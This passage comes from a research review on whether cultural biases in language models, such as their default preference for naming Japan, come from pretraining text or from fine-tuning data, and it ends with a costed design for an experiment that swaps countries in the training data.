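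noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

In 49 of 117 cases, the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. A friendly or combative tone in the instructions moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question.

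Refusals add to the difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer about homosexuality and abortion under every wording, and AceGPT, a model developed for Arabic, refused to answer about national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. Countries differ strongly on these questions. A model that avoids controversial topics is therefore hard to place, for reasons that have little to do with its values.

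All ten models with a position on the map, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half, which the paper associates with Western values. An earlier study by Tao and colleagues attributed this pattern to training data. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute it more to the survey than to the data, because models built for other regions did not move towards those regions on the map.

Their results support only part of that argument. They make it risky to call one model more Western than another. But the ratio divides by the variation between models, so if all 12 had similar Western values, it would be high even though the group's position was reliable. The researchers also asked every question in English, so they can't tell whether the Chinese models would answer differently in Chinese. Those models may have learned Western answers from English text or from other chatbots. We probably know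 each model's values less precisely than the survey suggests, but training data could still explain the shared position.

The same check would be useful for country references. CROQ used one template for all its questions, and nobody has reported how much Japan's share changes with the wording. The average rise for Japan is large and appears in several model families, so rewording is unlikely to remove it. Smaller changes, such as the slight average fall for the United States, could easily come from the wording.

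### A checklist for comparing base and chat models

1. Give both versions the same questions and the same worked examples. Test the chat model with and without its chat markers, and try more than one prompt on the base model.
2. Use examples that involve no country or culture, and repeat the test with a different set.
3. Use the same temperature and other sampling settings for both versions.
4. Ask for exactly one place. If a model lists several anyway, count the first one separately.
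5. Report refusals, answers without a place and copied examples as separate figures. Compare the countries on the questions that both versions answered, as well as on all of them.
6. When scoring by probability, report how much probability the permitted answers receive in total. Allow for brackets, spaces and line breaks, and check the scores against answers that the model writes out.
7. Reverse the order of the options, and include questions with known answers to confirm that the base model can use the format.
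8. Vary the wording and repeat the runs. Treat a difference between the two versions as an effect of training only if it is clearly larger than the differences that these changes produce.
9. Find out whether the base model's late pretraining included instructions or chatbot answers. If the developer doesn't publish this, look for signs of earlier tuning that don't depend on the preference under study, and report the results with and without any model that shows them.
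10. Ask some of the questions again with the country stated, in the same language, to separate what each version knows from what it assumes.

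## What happens when training data are swapped between models?

When researchers swapped the fine-tuning data of two language models, the models' cognitive biases depended somewhat more on the base model than on the data, though some biases followed the data. No published swap experiment seems to have counted references to countries, so this is only indirect evidence about the preference for Japan. Other experiments change the pretraining text or train a finished model further on text from one region, but most measure knowledge, values or stereotypes rather than which places a model mentions by default.

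### Why change the data?

Comparing released models, even many of them, doesn't help much in finding which training stage causes cultural bias, because each model has its own pretraining text, post-training data, size and tokeniser. For example, Nguyen and Ahmad placed the Chinese model Yi-6B about half a unit from GPT-4o on their map of values, but this doesn't show which stage made the two similar.

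If an experimenter changes only the fine-tuning data, any difference in the results must come from those data or from chance. Cross-tuning trains each of two base models on each of two fine-tuning datasets, which gives four combinations. Because two runs on identical data can give different results, each combination needs several runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other chance elements of training.

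### The arithmetic of a swap

Suppose that Japan's share of references in the four tuned models is as follows:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Base B | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Using dataset 1 instead of dataset 2 raises the share by 0.16 for both base models (the dataset effect). Using base A instead of base B raises it by 0.04 with both datasets (the base effect). The interaction, the dataset's effect on base A minus its effect on base B, is zero. The dataset accounts for 80% of the 0.20 difference between the highest and lowest shares, and the base model accounts for the other 20%.

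Now suppose the shares are these:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Base B | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Dataset 1 adds 0.18 for base A but only 0.02 for base B, an average of 0.10. The base effect, calculated the same way, is also 0.10. The interaction is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16, larger than either effect. Japan becomes prominent only when base A is combined with dataset 1.

How much of the difference between 0.30 and 0.10 we attribute to pretraining depends on whether we replace the base model or the dataset first. If we replace base A first, Japan's share falls from 0.30 to 0.12, so the base model accounts for 90% of the difference. If we replace dataset 1 first, the share also falls to 0.12, and the base model accounts for only the remaining 10%. Both calculations are correct. Their average, 50%, would mislead anyone who wants to reduce Japan's share, since replacing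 either the base model or the dataset alone removes 90% of the difference.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or odds. In the example with no interaction in probabilities, dataset 1 multiplies the odds of Japan by 2.6 for base A and by 3.2 for base B, which is a small interaction in odds. Preference tuning acts on odds, so it makes sense to check both.

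The interaction is harder to measure than the dataset and base effects because it is a difference between two differences. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05 and each combination of dataset and base model has three runs, the standard error is about 0.03 for the dataset and base effects and 0.06 for the interaction. Such an experiment would probably detect an interaction of 0.16 but not one of 0.05.

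### Cross-tuning and cognitive biases

Itzhak and colleagues introduced cross-tuning to find the source of cognitive biases. They used OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B because the training data for both are public and their original fine-tuning had left them with opposite biases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the certainty effect was −0.13 in OLMo and 0.17 in T5. For valid arguments, belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is) was −0.32 in OLMo and 0.50 in T5.

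OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2, then fine-tuned each base model on each dataset with three seeds, which gave them 12 models.

They tested 32 biases, most of them with 1,000 pairs of questions each. One question in each pair is neutral and the other contains something meant to trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, for instance, both questions ask the model how much of a company's testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure, but the biased one first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score measures how much the two answers differ.

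To see which models had similar biases, the researchers grouped them by base model and then by dataset, and calculated a *silhouette score* for each grouping. For each model, this compares the average distance to other models in its group (a) with the average distance to models in the other group (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The average over all models is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap.

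| What the comparison used | Grouped by base model | Grouped by dataset | Grouped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, one score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| OLMo and T5, scores for separate scenarios | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Llama-2 and Mistral, scores for separate scenarios | 0.096 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

The last row comes from six versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. In every row, grouping the models by base model works better than grouping them by dataset. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning data adjust them only slightly.

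### How strong is this evidence?

All of these silhouette scores are close to zero. When each model had one score per bias, models with the same base were on average only 11% closer to each other than models with different bases, and models with the same dataset were 4% closer than models with different datasets. The base model mattered more, but neither grouping separates the models well.

Individual biases also behaved differently from one another. These are averages over the three seeds:

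| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Belief bias and the framing effect (responding differently to the same facts in different words) depend mainly on the base model, while loss aversion depends mainly on the dataset. For mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its label), OLMo scored lower when trained on Tulu-2 than on Flan, but T5 scored higher, so the dataset's effect depended on the base model. In the published averages, the base model has the larger effect for 18 of the 32 biases, the dataset has the larger effect for 13, and the two tie for one. It is therefore fair to describe the biases overall as coming "mainly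 from pretraining", but the source of a particular bias can't be reliably inferred from that.

Some of these differences are probably noise. In its three runs on Tulu-2, OLMo scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias. Even when trained on the original data, the new models only partly reproduced the biases of the original fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

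The base models also differ in more than their pretraining text. T5 learned by filling gaps in text and uses separate parts to read the input and write the output, while OLMo learned by predicting the next token. Llama-2 and Mistral are more alike, so such differences are less likely to explain their results. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by base model would fit the results best one time in ten by chance.

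The fine-tuning method could also have exaggerated the influence of pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, so the fine-tuning data may have had less influence than in full fine-tuning. However, their models achieved at least 85% of the original models' improvement on a general knowledge test, and the Llama-2 and Mistral versions had been fully fine-tuned.

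A bigger problem for country references is that each score compares answers to two versions of a question, so a constant preference for one answer largely cancels out. A model that names Japan whenever a prompt doesn't specify a country has such a preference, and this method could miss it even if the questions were about countries.

### Why the findings about countries can also be true

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that country references change most during supervised fine-tuning. This does not necessarily contradict the cross-tuning results, because their study compared models before and after a training stage, while cross-tuning compares models trained on different data.

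Suppose Japan's share is 8% in base model A and 4% in base model B, and fine-tuning on either of two datasets raises it to 32% in A and 16% in B. Comparing each model before and after fine-tuning shows a fourfold increase, which suggests that fine-tuning matters a great deal, but swapping the datasets shows no dataset effect and a base-model effect of 16 percentage points. This could happen if fine-tuning strengthens a preference the base model already has, or if both datasets contain answers from chatbots that favour Japan.

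A preference for a country may also be easier to learn from fine-tuning examples than most cognitive biases. A single answer about a family in Kyoto is a direct example of choosing Japan, whereas anchoring shows only in the difference between two answers. Opinions are more like country references in this respect, and in *Value Drifts*, copies of one base model took different positions after training on different datasets.

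Some evidence suggests that the base model also affects which countries a model refers to. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models were fine-tuned on nearly the same data but came to favour different countries. Bladon and Bent found that post-training moved Qwen strongly towards China on disputes between countries, but nobody has tested whether the same post-training data would have this effect on a different base model.

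### Data that help one model and hurt another

Work on cultural knowledge, values and norms provides evidence that the effect of training data can depend on the model. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on each of the same 32 datasets separately (9 in Arabic, 10 in Japanese and 13 in Chinese). The models were a version of Llama, a version of Mistral and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. They also selected examples from some datasets by features such as variety of vocabulary, and compared the results with those for random selections of the same size.

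One selection from CIDAR, an Arabic instruction dataset, raised the DeepSeek model's average result by 0.117 but lowered Llama's by 0.112. A selection from a Chinese dataset raised Llama's by 0.244 and lowered Mistral's by 0.109. These changes are fractions of the range of scores on each test.

These figures are among the largest gains and losses in the study, so they exaggerate the typical interaction. Each also comes from a single seed, and all three models had already been through post-training. Still, Masoud and colleagues found that no method of selecting examples worked best for every model and language. So a dataset that makes one model name a wider range of countries may not do the same for another.

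### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct way to test the effect of pretraining text is to train models from scratch on different text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their mix of pretraining data. They measured how often each model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a matching sentence that contradicted the stereotype. A neutral model would do so half the time.

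On one of the two tests, a model trained only on Dolma scored 61.0% and one trained only on DCLM, another large English collection, scored 61.9%. A model trained on a mixture with 75% DCLM scored 63.5%, higher than either. Filtering the data to keep only the best-rated tenth of documents raised the score on the other test by 3.7 percentage points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

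Differences this small could be partly due to chance. Among ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, the overall scores had standard deviations of about one percentage point, and the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points. *IndoBias* (2026) trained a small Indonesian model from scratch on each of three text collections, but with only one seed, so it can't separate the effect of the text from seed variation.

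Yahia and colleagues also followed models through training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotypes appeared mostly within the first 7% of pretraining and changed little during post-training. They conclude that reducing bias requires changes to pretraining. Their results are good evidence that these stereotypes arise in pretraining, but changing the data mix may not remove them, since all 25 mixes produced broadly similar patterns.

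Their method, which compares sentence probabilities, may also miss what post-training changes. A chat model could still give a stereotyped sentence a higher probability but avoid writing it. Thaler and colleagues found a large shift towards women in the texts OLMo-7B wrote after supervised fine-tuning. Country references also appear in the text a model writes, so we can infer little about them from the stability of sentence probabilities.

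Pretraining experiments on bias need not be very expensive. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that a small collection of text made for low-cost research could produce much the same biases as the text used to train BERT, an older, widely studied model. The small models used in such experiments can't answer open questions well, but researchers could measure the probabilities they give to country names.

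### Following knowledge from one language to another

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025) studied how cultural knowledge passes between languages. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after removing every character from other scripts so that they knew exactly what the model could have learned from English. They then trained copies of the model further on Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian text without Latin letters.

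The further training also included translated sentence pairs. In one condition, each English sentence appeared next to its translation, and in the other, the same sentences and translations appeared as separate documents. Since the text was identical, any difference in the models' knowledge beyond random variation had to come from pairing the sentences with their translations.

Seeing them together helped knowledge from all four languages reach English. It also helped knowledge from English reach Korean and Chinese, but helped much less with Tibetan and Mongolian. The amount of relevant text may explain the difference. Documents containing the tested facts about Tibetan culture were about 60 times as common in the Tibetan text as in English Wikipedia, while those about Korean culture were about twice as common in the Korean text. Facts that passed from English to another language appeared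 in an average of 9.0 English documents, compared with 4.2 for all the facts tested.

The evidence for Korean is weak because accuracy on the Korean-language questions stayed between about 23% and 27%, close to guessing. But the experiment is unusually well controlled, and its results show that the arrangement of pretraining text can matter as well as the amount. All the questions specified a culture, so they tested knowledge rather than defaults. Researchers could use the same models to study how a default forms by measuring which country the models assign the highest probability when a question names none.

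### Adding a region's text to an existing model

Training from scratch is expensive, so developers often continue pretraining an existing model on text in another language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* found that, for Japanese, this was about as cost-efficient as training from scratch, even for improving cultural understanding. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) reports that continued pretraining raised a Llama chat model's average score on general tests in Macedonian from 0.47 to 0.52. Fine-tuning on Macedonian instructions then added another 0.02. Since the fine-tuning came after the extra pretraining, we don't know how much it would have raised the score on its own.

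Mukherjee, Caliskan and colleagues, in *Global Gallery*, came close to separating the two for Swahili. They used Llama 2 and Uliza, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on Swahili text, and tested both on questions about Kenya. These are the scores with prompts in Swahili:

| | Translated Alpaca instructions | Curated Swahili and English instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.31 | Not tested |
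| Uliza 7B | 0.31 | 0.41 |

They conclude that pretraining in a country's main language improves cultural knowledge. For Kenya, however, the extra pretraining made no difference when the instructions stayed the same, and the score rose only with the curated instructions. They did not test Llama 2 with the curated instructions alone, so it might have gained as much without the extra pretraining. The improvement is also small. Each language had only 150 questions for six countries, so 0.10 would be two or three questions about Kenya.

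More regional training doesn't reliably make a model more knowledgeable about a region. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared four models built for India with the general models on which their developers had built them. The figures are the percentages of correct answers to questions about each country's culture:

| Original model → Indian model | India, % | United States, % |
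|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama-2-7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma-7B → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the questions about India, and only slightly. There were 46 of these questions, so a change of two percentage points is about one question, and Gajendra's fall is the only large change. The Indian models' values weren't especially Indian either. On a map based on survey answers to the default prompts, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the six Indian models tested was.

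Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of Indian cultural material, especially in pretraining. That is plausible, but none of these pairs varies only the amount of such material. There may have been too little regional training to change the models much, or its data may have contained Western attitudes in Indian languages. A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to its cultural alignment. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models from China matched American culture better than models from the United States did.

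### Fine-tuning in other languages

In two studies, translating fine-tuning data did not consistently improve models' cultural knowledge, which suggests that the language of the data does not by itself determine a model's culture. Mukherjee and colleagues translated Alpaca into five languages and fine-tuned Llama 2 on each version. Cultural knowledge did not improve consistently. On questions about China, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.50 when trained and prompted in English but 0.25 when trained and prompted in Chinese. Sahu and colleagues also found little benefit from translating cultural examples. Accuracy on BLEnD was 32.0% with the examples in local languages and 31.1% with the English originals.

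Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, tested values instead. They trained mT5, a small multilingual model, on the same sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, then asked it 237 survey questions in 13 languages. Training on 2,000 religious sentences changed between 9% and 43% of its answers, depending on the languages and the text. But on average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one of the four training languages.

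Neutral text had a large effect too. Training on Wikipedia changed up to about a third of the answers, and among the news sources tested, the politically neutral Reuters tended to change the most. So a model's values can shift even when the training text doesn't promote any, and the same could be true of which countries it refers to.

Fine-tuning aimed at one group can also affect answers about others. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked models how people of a given country, age, sex and level of education would answer when asked how religious they are. Bielik, a Polish model, did worst on five groups of Americans. After it was fine-tuned on 1,180 typical answers from these groups to questions that weren't about religion, its error for them fell by 16.8%, but the five groups it did worst on were now all older Chinese people.

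That list was likely to change somewhat once the original five had improved. But Czolgowski and Iyasele also compared results by country and concluded that the bias had moved rather than disappeared. This is partly unavoidable with shares of country references, because they add up to 100%, so a smaller share for Japan means a larger share for some other country.

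## What experiment would separate the two causes for country references?

The experiment would train copies of one small open model on every combination of different versions of the pretraining text and the SFT data, then count how often each copy names each country. It would be most informative when the two kinds of data favoured different countries. Suppose the pretraining text were edited so that Canada appeared in it the way Japan normally does, while the SFT data still favoured Japan. Whichever of the two countries the finished model named more often would show which data had more influence.

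It is now feasible to pretrain copies of a small model on different texts and fine-tune them all on the same instructions, an experiment that Itzhak and colleagues considered but dismissed as "costly and unrealistic". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares five versions of pretraining, each followed by the same SFT, at two model sizes (1.7 billion parameters with 100 billion tokens, and 3 billion with 500 billion). In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 210 billion tokens with deliberate changes to the data.

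### Twelve conditions

The design has three factors:

- **Pretraining text:** as it is, or with Japan and Canada exchanged.
- **SFT data:** as they are, with country references removed, or with references balanced across countries.
- **Preference tuning:** off or on.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. Researchers run SFT on each base model separately with each of the three datasets. They test each resulting model before and after preference tuning, so the "off" condition needs no extra training.

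Researchers should run a pilot first, because a small model might not favour Japan at all. OLMo-2-7B came to favour the United States. The pilot should fine-tune an existing small base model separately on the Think data and the ordinary chat data, to find out which SFT data to edit. Both need testing because Olmo-3-7B's references to Japan rose during training on the Think data, before training on the ordinary chat data. If neither dataset makes Japan prominent, the experiment needs a larger model.

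### Editing the pretraining text

The obvious edit is to remove most of the text about Japan, but this also removes information about the country, so the model might name Japan less often for that reason alone. It also changes the mix of topics and leaves less text to train on. A control version would lose the same amount of text about another country, matched by subject, source and quality, and both versions would repeat some of the remaining text to replace the amount removed.

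Exchanging two countries has fewer side effects. A program replaces "Japan" with "Canada" and "Canada" with "Japan" throughout, and does the same with "Japanese" and "Canadian" except where "Japanese" means the language. The topics, the length and most of the wording stay the same. Canada is a good partner because it accounts for 3.4% of the English cultural documents that Sahu and colleagues tagged, and Japan accounts for at most that share. Yet Canada isn't among the twelve countries that chat models name most often in CROQ. If the two countries have similar amounts of text, the exchange tests whether the kind of text written about Japan makes models choose Japan. An exchange with a country that has much less text, such as Peru, would test whether the amount matters too.

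The edited text will contain false statements, such as that Kyoto is in Canada. A model trained on it might choose Canada and then describe a temple in Kyoto, so researchers should count the country the model names rather than infer one from the details. They should also swap two unrelated countries, such as Italy and Brazil, in a few control runs. If Japan's share falls in those runs too, the contradictions themselves are affecting the model.

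Every version of the base model should also be trained without the instructions and model-written text in Olmo 3's mid-training data, so that only SFT introduces such examples.

### Editing the SFT data

The examples to edit are those in which the answer names a country and the prompt doesn't. To find them, a language model has to read the prompt and the answer together, including any written reasoning. The search is large but practical. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts 2,152,112 examples in Olmo 3's ordinary SFT dataset. It discards almost 10% of them because messages are missing or empty, and every version in this experiment should leave them out too.

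Deleting the examples with country references leaves the model fewer open questions to train on, which could lower its answer rate. The control is a model trained after deleting the same number of examples without country references, matched by subject and answer length. Rewriting the answers to name no place would be worse than deleting the examples, because it would teach the model to avoid naming places.

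For the balanced version, a language model rewrites each answer to refer to a country drawn at random from a fixed list. Rewriting also adds the model's style to the data and may make the answers longer. To control for this, the same model should also rewrite the original answers without changing the country. Both sets of rewrites should stay within about 10% of the original length. These control datasets need testing only on the unedited base models.

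Removal is a better test of the cause than balancing. After removal, a preference from pretraining can still appear, so if Japan's share falls more than it does in the control, that is evidence that the SFT examples caused the preference. Balancing teaches the model to choose evenly, which might suppress a preference from any source, so a fall after balancing would show that the remedy works but give little evidence about the cause.

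A final check is to train one copy on answers rewritten to favour Peru. If Peru's share doesn't rise, the model is too small or the training too weak to learn a preference from these examples, so finding that removal has no effect would mean little.

### Editing the preference data

Preference tuning can change how long answers are and how often the model answers, as well as which places it names. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted answer lengths in Olmo 3's preference data to encourage concise replies. One control is to run DPO with the "better" label assigned at random in each pair, which keeps the amount of training the same but removes any consistent preference. Another is to leave out every pair in which either answer names a country. If Japan's share still rises, a preference for Japan in the labels can't be the direct cause, and sharpening becomes more likely.

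Preference tuning is worth testing on every version of the pretraining text, because a difference in pretraining can be almost invisible after SFT and appear later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) changed only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining and then gave all models the same SFT and DPO. After SFT, their refusal rates on safety tests were similar, at 88% to 90%. During DPO, however, the rate fell about 8 points less in models trained on safety text at the end of pretraining than in models trained on ordinary web text.

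### What to measure

Every checkpoint should get identical plain-text prompts with the same neutral examples, and the chat versions should also get them in their usual format.

The first measure is the probability of each country's name. The prompt ends with "I'll choose", and researchers calculate how likely each of 195 countries is to come next, adding together alternative names such as "America" and "the United States". They then divide each country's probability by the total for all countries and report that total separately. This measure suits small models. Zhang and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank questions to study how knowledge passes between languages because their half-billion-parameter models followed instructions poorly. Ettinger and colleagues found that probability-based scores can reveal differences between small models whose accuracy is still no better than guessing.

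With probabilities for each question, researchers can separate sharpening from an added preference. For the odds of Japan against the United States, they fit

log(odds after training) = γ · log(odds before training) + b

across all the questions. Sharpening gives a slope γ above 1 with b near 0. An added preference for Japan gives a positive b with γ near 1. Suppose the odds before training are 2 to 1 on one question and 1 to 2 on another. Sharpening with γ = 2 makes them 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, while a preference that multiplies the odds by four makes them 8 to 1 and 2 to 1. The odds before training should be averages over several wordings, since random error in them makes the slope look smaller than it is.

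The second measure is sampled text, which shows what users would read. Bhatia and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, but 1 is better here, because lowering the temperature itself makes the most likely answers more frequent. Researchers should also fix the maximum length, report shares of answered questions and keep the results for each question.

The Olmo models were trained mainly on English, so the first round would be in English. Chinese and Korean would be useful next, because chat models in CROQ named Japan more often than the United States in Chinese and less often in Korean. Testing them would need a base model pretrained on all three languages, with the countries exchanged in each language.

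### How many questions?

If a model names Japan in a share p of n answers, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,320 answers and a share of 26%, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points. For the difference between two models with about the same share, it is 3.3 points if their answers are independent. It is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, because some questions prompt most models to refer to Japan.

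CROQ's questions aren't independent either, since each of its 66 subtopics has 20 similar ones. If answers within a subtopic have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 1,320 questions are then equivalent to about 455 independent ones, and the margin for a single model grows to 4.0 points. Doubling the number of questions in each subtopic would reduce it only to 3.7, while doubling the number of subtopics would reduce it to 2.8. The larger margin matters for claims about culture in general, but it matters less when comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation between subtopics cancels out.

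### How many training runs?

These margins describe one trained model. Repeating the training with another random seed may change Japan's share by several points, and asking more questions can't reduce that variation. Nobody has published a measurement of it for country references, so the pilot should fine-tune one base model about five times, with a different seed each time.

The table shows about how many pretraining runs each version of the text needs for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the 5% significance level. The estimates are based on equal variation from pretraining seeds and SFT seeds, and do not include error from the questions.

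| Effect to detect | Seeds vary by 3 points (standard deviation) | Seeds vary by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Removing country references from the SFT data | 2 | 3 |
| Exchanging countries in the pretraining text | 4 | 7 |
| Interaction between the two | 4 | 9 |

Measuring the SFT effect takes the fewest runs because researchers fine-tune every base model on every dataset, so differences between base models cancel out. These differences don't cancel when researchers compare two versions of the pretraining text. Fine-tuning one base model many times doesn't solve this, because every copy inherits that model's chance features.

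Four seeds per version is reasonable if the pilot finds a standard deviation near 3 points. That means 8 pretraining runs, 24 SFT runs and 24 preference-tuning runs, plus the controls. The learning rate and other settings should be the same across conditions. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates at each stage of post-training and kept the best, which is sensible for building a product but would add another difference between the conditions here.

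### Reading the results

Each explanation leads to a different pattern. The first column of results assumes unedited SFT data, and the other two assume unedited pretraining text.

| Explanation | Japan and Canada exchanged in pretraining | Country references removed from SFT | Preference tuning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from pretraining text | Canada takes Japan's place, already in the base model | Little change | Little change |
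| Installation by SFT examples | Japan stays the favourite | Japan's rise disappears | Little change |
| Raters who prefer Japan | Japan still rises during preference tuning | Little change | Japan rises, but not without the pairs that name countries |
| Sharpening | Canada takes Japan's place and gains during post-training | The rise remains | A further rise, even without those pairs, and a slope above 1 |
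| Latent preference | Canada takes Japan's place, but the base model shows it only with a good prompt | The full preference still appears | Little change, and a slope near 1 |
| Names and tokens | Japan stays the favourite, even in the base model | Little change | Little change |
| Interaction of text and SFT examples | Neither country is prominent | Japan's rise disappears | Depends on the preference data |

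In the exchange, a rise in references to Canada is as important as a fall in references to Japan. If references to Japan fall but those to Canada don't rise, the edit may simply have damaged the model's knowledge of Japan.

A mixed result is quite likely. Suppose Japan's share is 28% with no edits, 14% after removal alone, 18% after the exchange alone and 6% after both. Removal lowers the share by 14 points with the original text and by 12 with the exchanged text. The exchange lowers it by 10 points with the original SFT data and by 8 without the country references. This would show that both causes are real and that the SFT examples have a somewhat larger effect, but the 2-point interaction would be too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers should decide before training how large a change counts as support for each explanation, because they could find an explanation for almost any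 set of twelve results afterwards.

### Models, data and cost

Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, including a sample of the pretraining mix with 150 billion tokens for experiments on a smaller budget. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second on each H100 processor and value an hour on one at $2. At that speed and price, pretraining would cost roughly the following, if speed is inversely proportional to model size:

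| Parameters | Tokens | One run | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 150 billion | $2,300 | $19,000 |
| 7 billion | 150 billion | $10,800 | $87,000 |
| 7 billion | 5.93 trillion (Olmo 3's full amount) | $428,000 | $3.4 million |

Small models often use processors less efficiently, so the cost in the first row could be twice as high. SFT adds less to the cost. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens. One pass through all of it would cost about $700 for the smallest model in the table, and each SFT run would use only part of it. The main experiment at this size should therefore cost tens of thousands of dollars, not counting staff time and the work of editing the data.

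Newer models may suit the experiment even better. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with intermediate checkpoints and training code. Ai2 (2026) also reports that Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, matches Olmo 3's accuracy on a test of general knowledge after training on 49% fewer tokens. The experiment can use a new architecture as long as every condition uses the same one, though the results might not carry over exactly to older models.

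Researchers could also split the cost of pretraining by sharing a run with other projects. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten unrelated experiments in a single training run, changing 1.8% of the tokens, and found negligible interference between them. Several country exchanges in one run would be more likely to interfere with each other, because one country's share of references can only grow if other countries' shares shrink.

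### Cheaper tests, ranked by what they can prove

**1. Fine-tuning an existing base model on edited SFT data** is the best value. If Japan's share rises as usual with the original data but not when direct examples of choosing Japan are removed, those examples caused at least part of the rise in that model. If it rises equally in both cases, they aren't the cause. With Olmo-3-7B, even a pass through all 45 billion post-training tokens would cost only about $3,200. Training should start from a checkpoint saved before mid-training, because mid-training includes instruction data. The test can't show which pretraining text matters, but repeating it on a second base model would show whether the effect depends on the base.

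**2. Researchers could continue pretraining on edited text.** Training Olmo-3-7B on another 500 million tokens would cost about $40, and Bordt and Pawelczyk provide software for such experiments on OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. A control model would need the same amount of unedited text, because extra pretraining itself has effects. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, models given no extra pretraining lost about 5.6 points more of their refusals during DPO than models given another 500 million tokens of ordinary web text.

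This test can prove that text can change a default, but not that it created the existing one, because the model still has everything it learned earlier. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Bordt and Pawelczyk found signs that text seen late in training has a disproportionate influence on the final model. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that removing pretrained behaviour through post-training is harder than the reverse, so a preference learned over trillions of tokens may be more durable than one added at the end.

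**3. Testing existing checkpoints** requires no training, but it shows when a preference appears rather than why. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists open checkpoints after SFT and after DPO for OLMo 2 models (1 to 32 billion parameters), Olmo 3 and several others. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 checkpoints from Olmo 3's pretraining, mid-training and long-text stages. Running the country-name test on these checkpoints would show whether Japan becomes more likely once mid-training adds instruction data.

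One of the listed models also allows a rough cross-tuning test with little extra work. Tülu-3-8B starts from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but its post-training recipe is close to that of OLMo 2. In CROQ, Meta's own chat version of Llama mentioned Japan and the United States about equally often, while OLMo-2-7B strongly favoured the United States after SFT. If Tülu-3-8B resembles OLMo-2-7B, that would suggest the post-training data matter more, and if it resembles Meta's chat version, that would suggest the base model does. The test can't measure an interaction between the base model and post-training, because the recipes aren't identical and nobody can post-train OLMo 2 on Meta's data.

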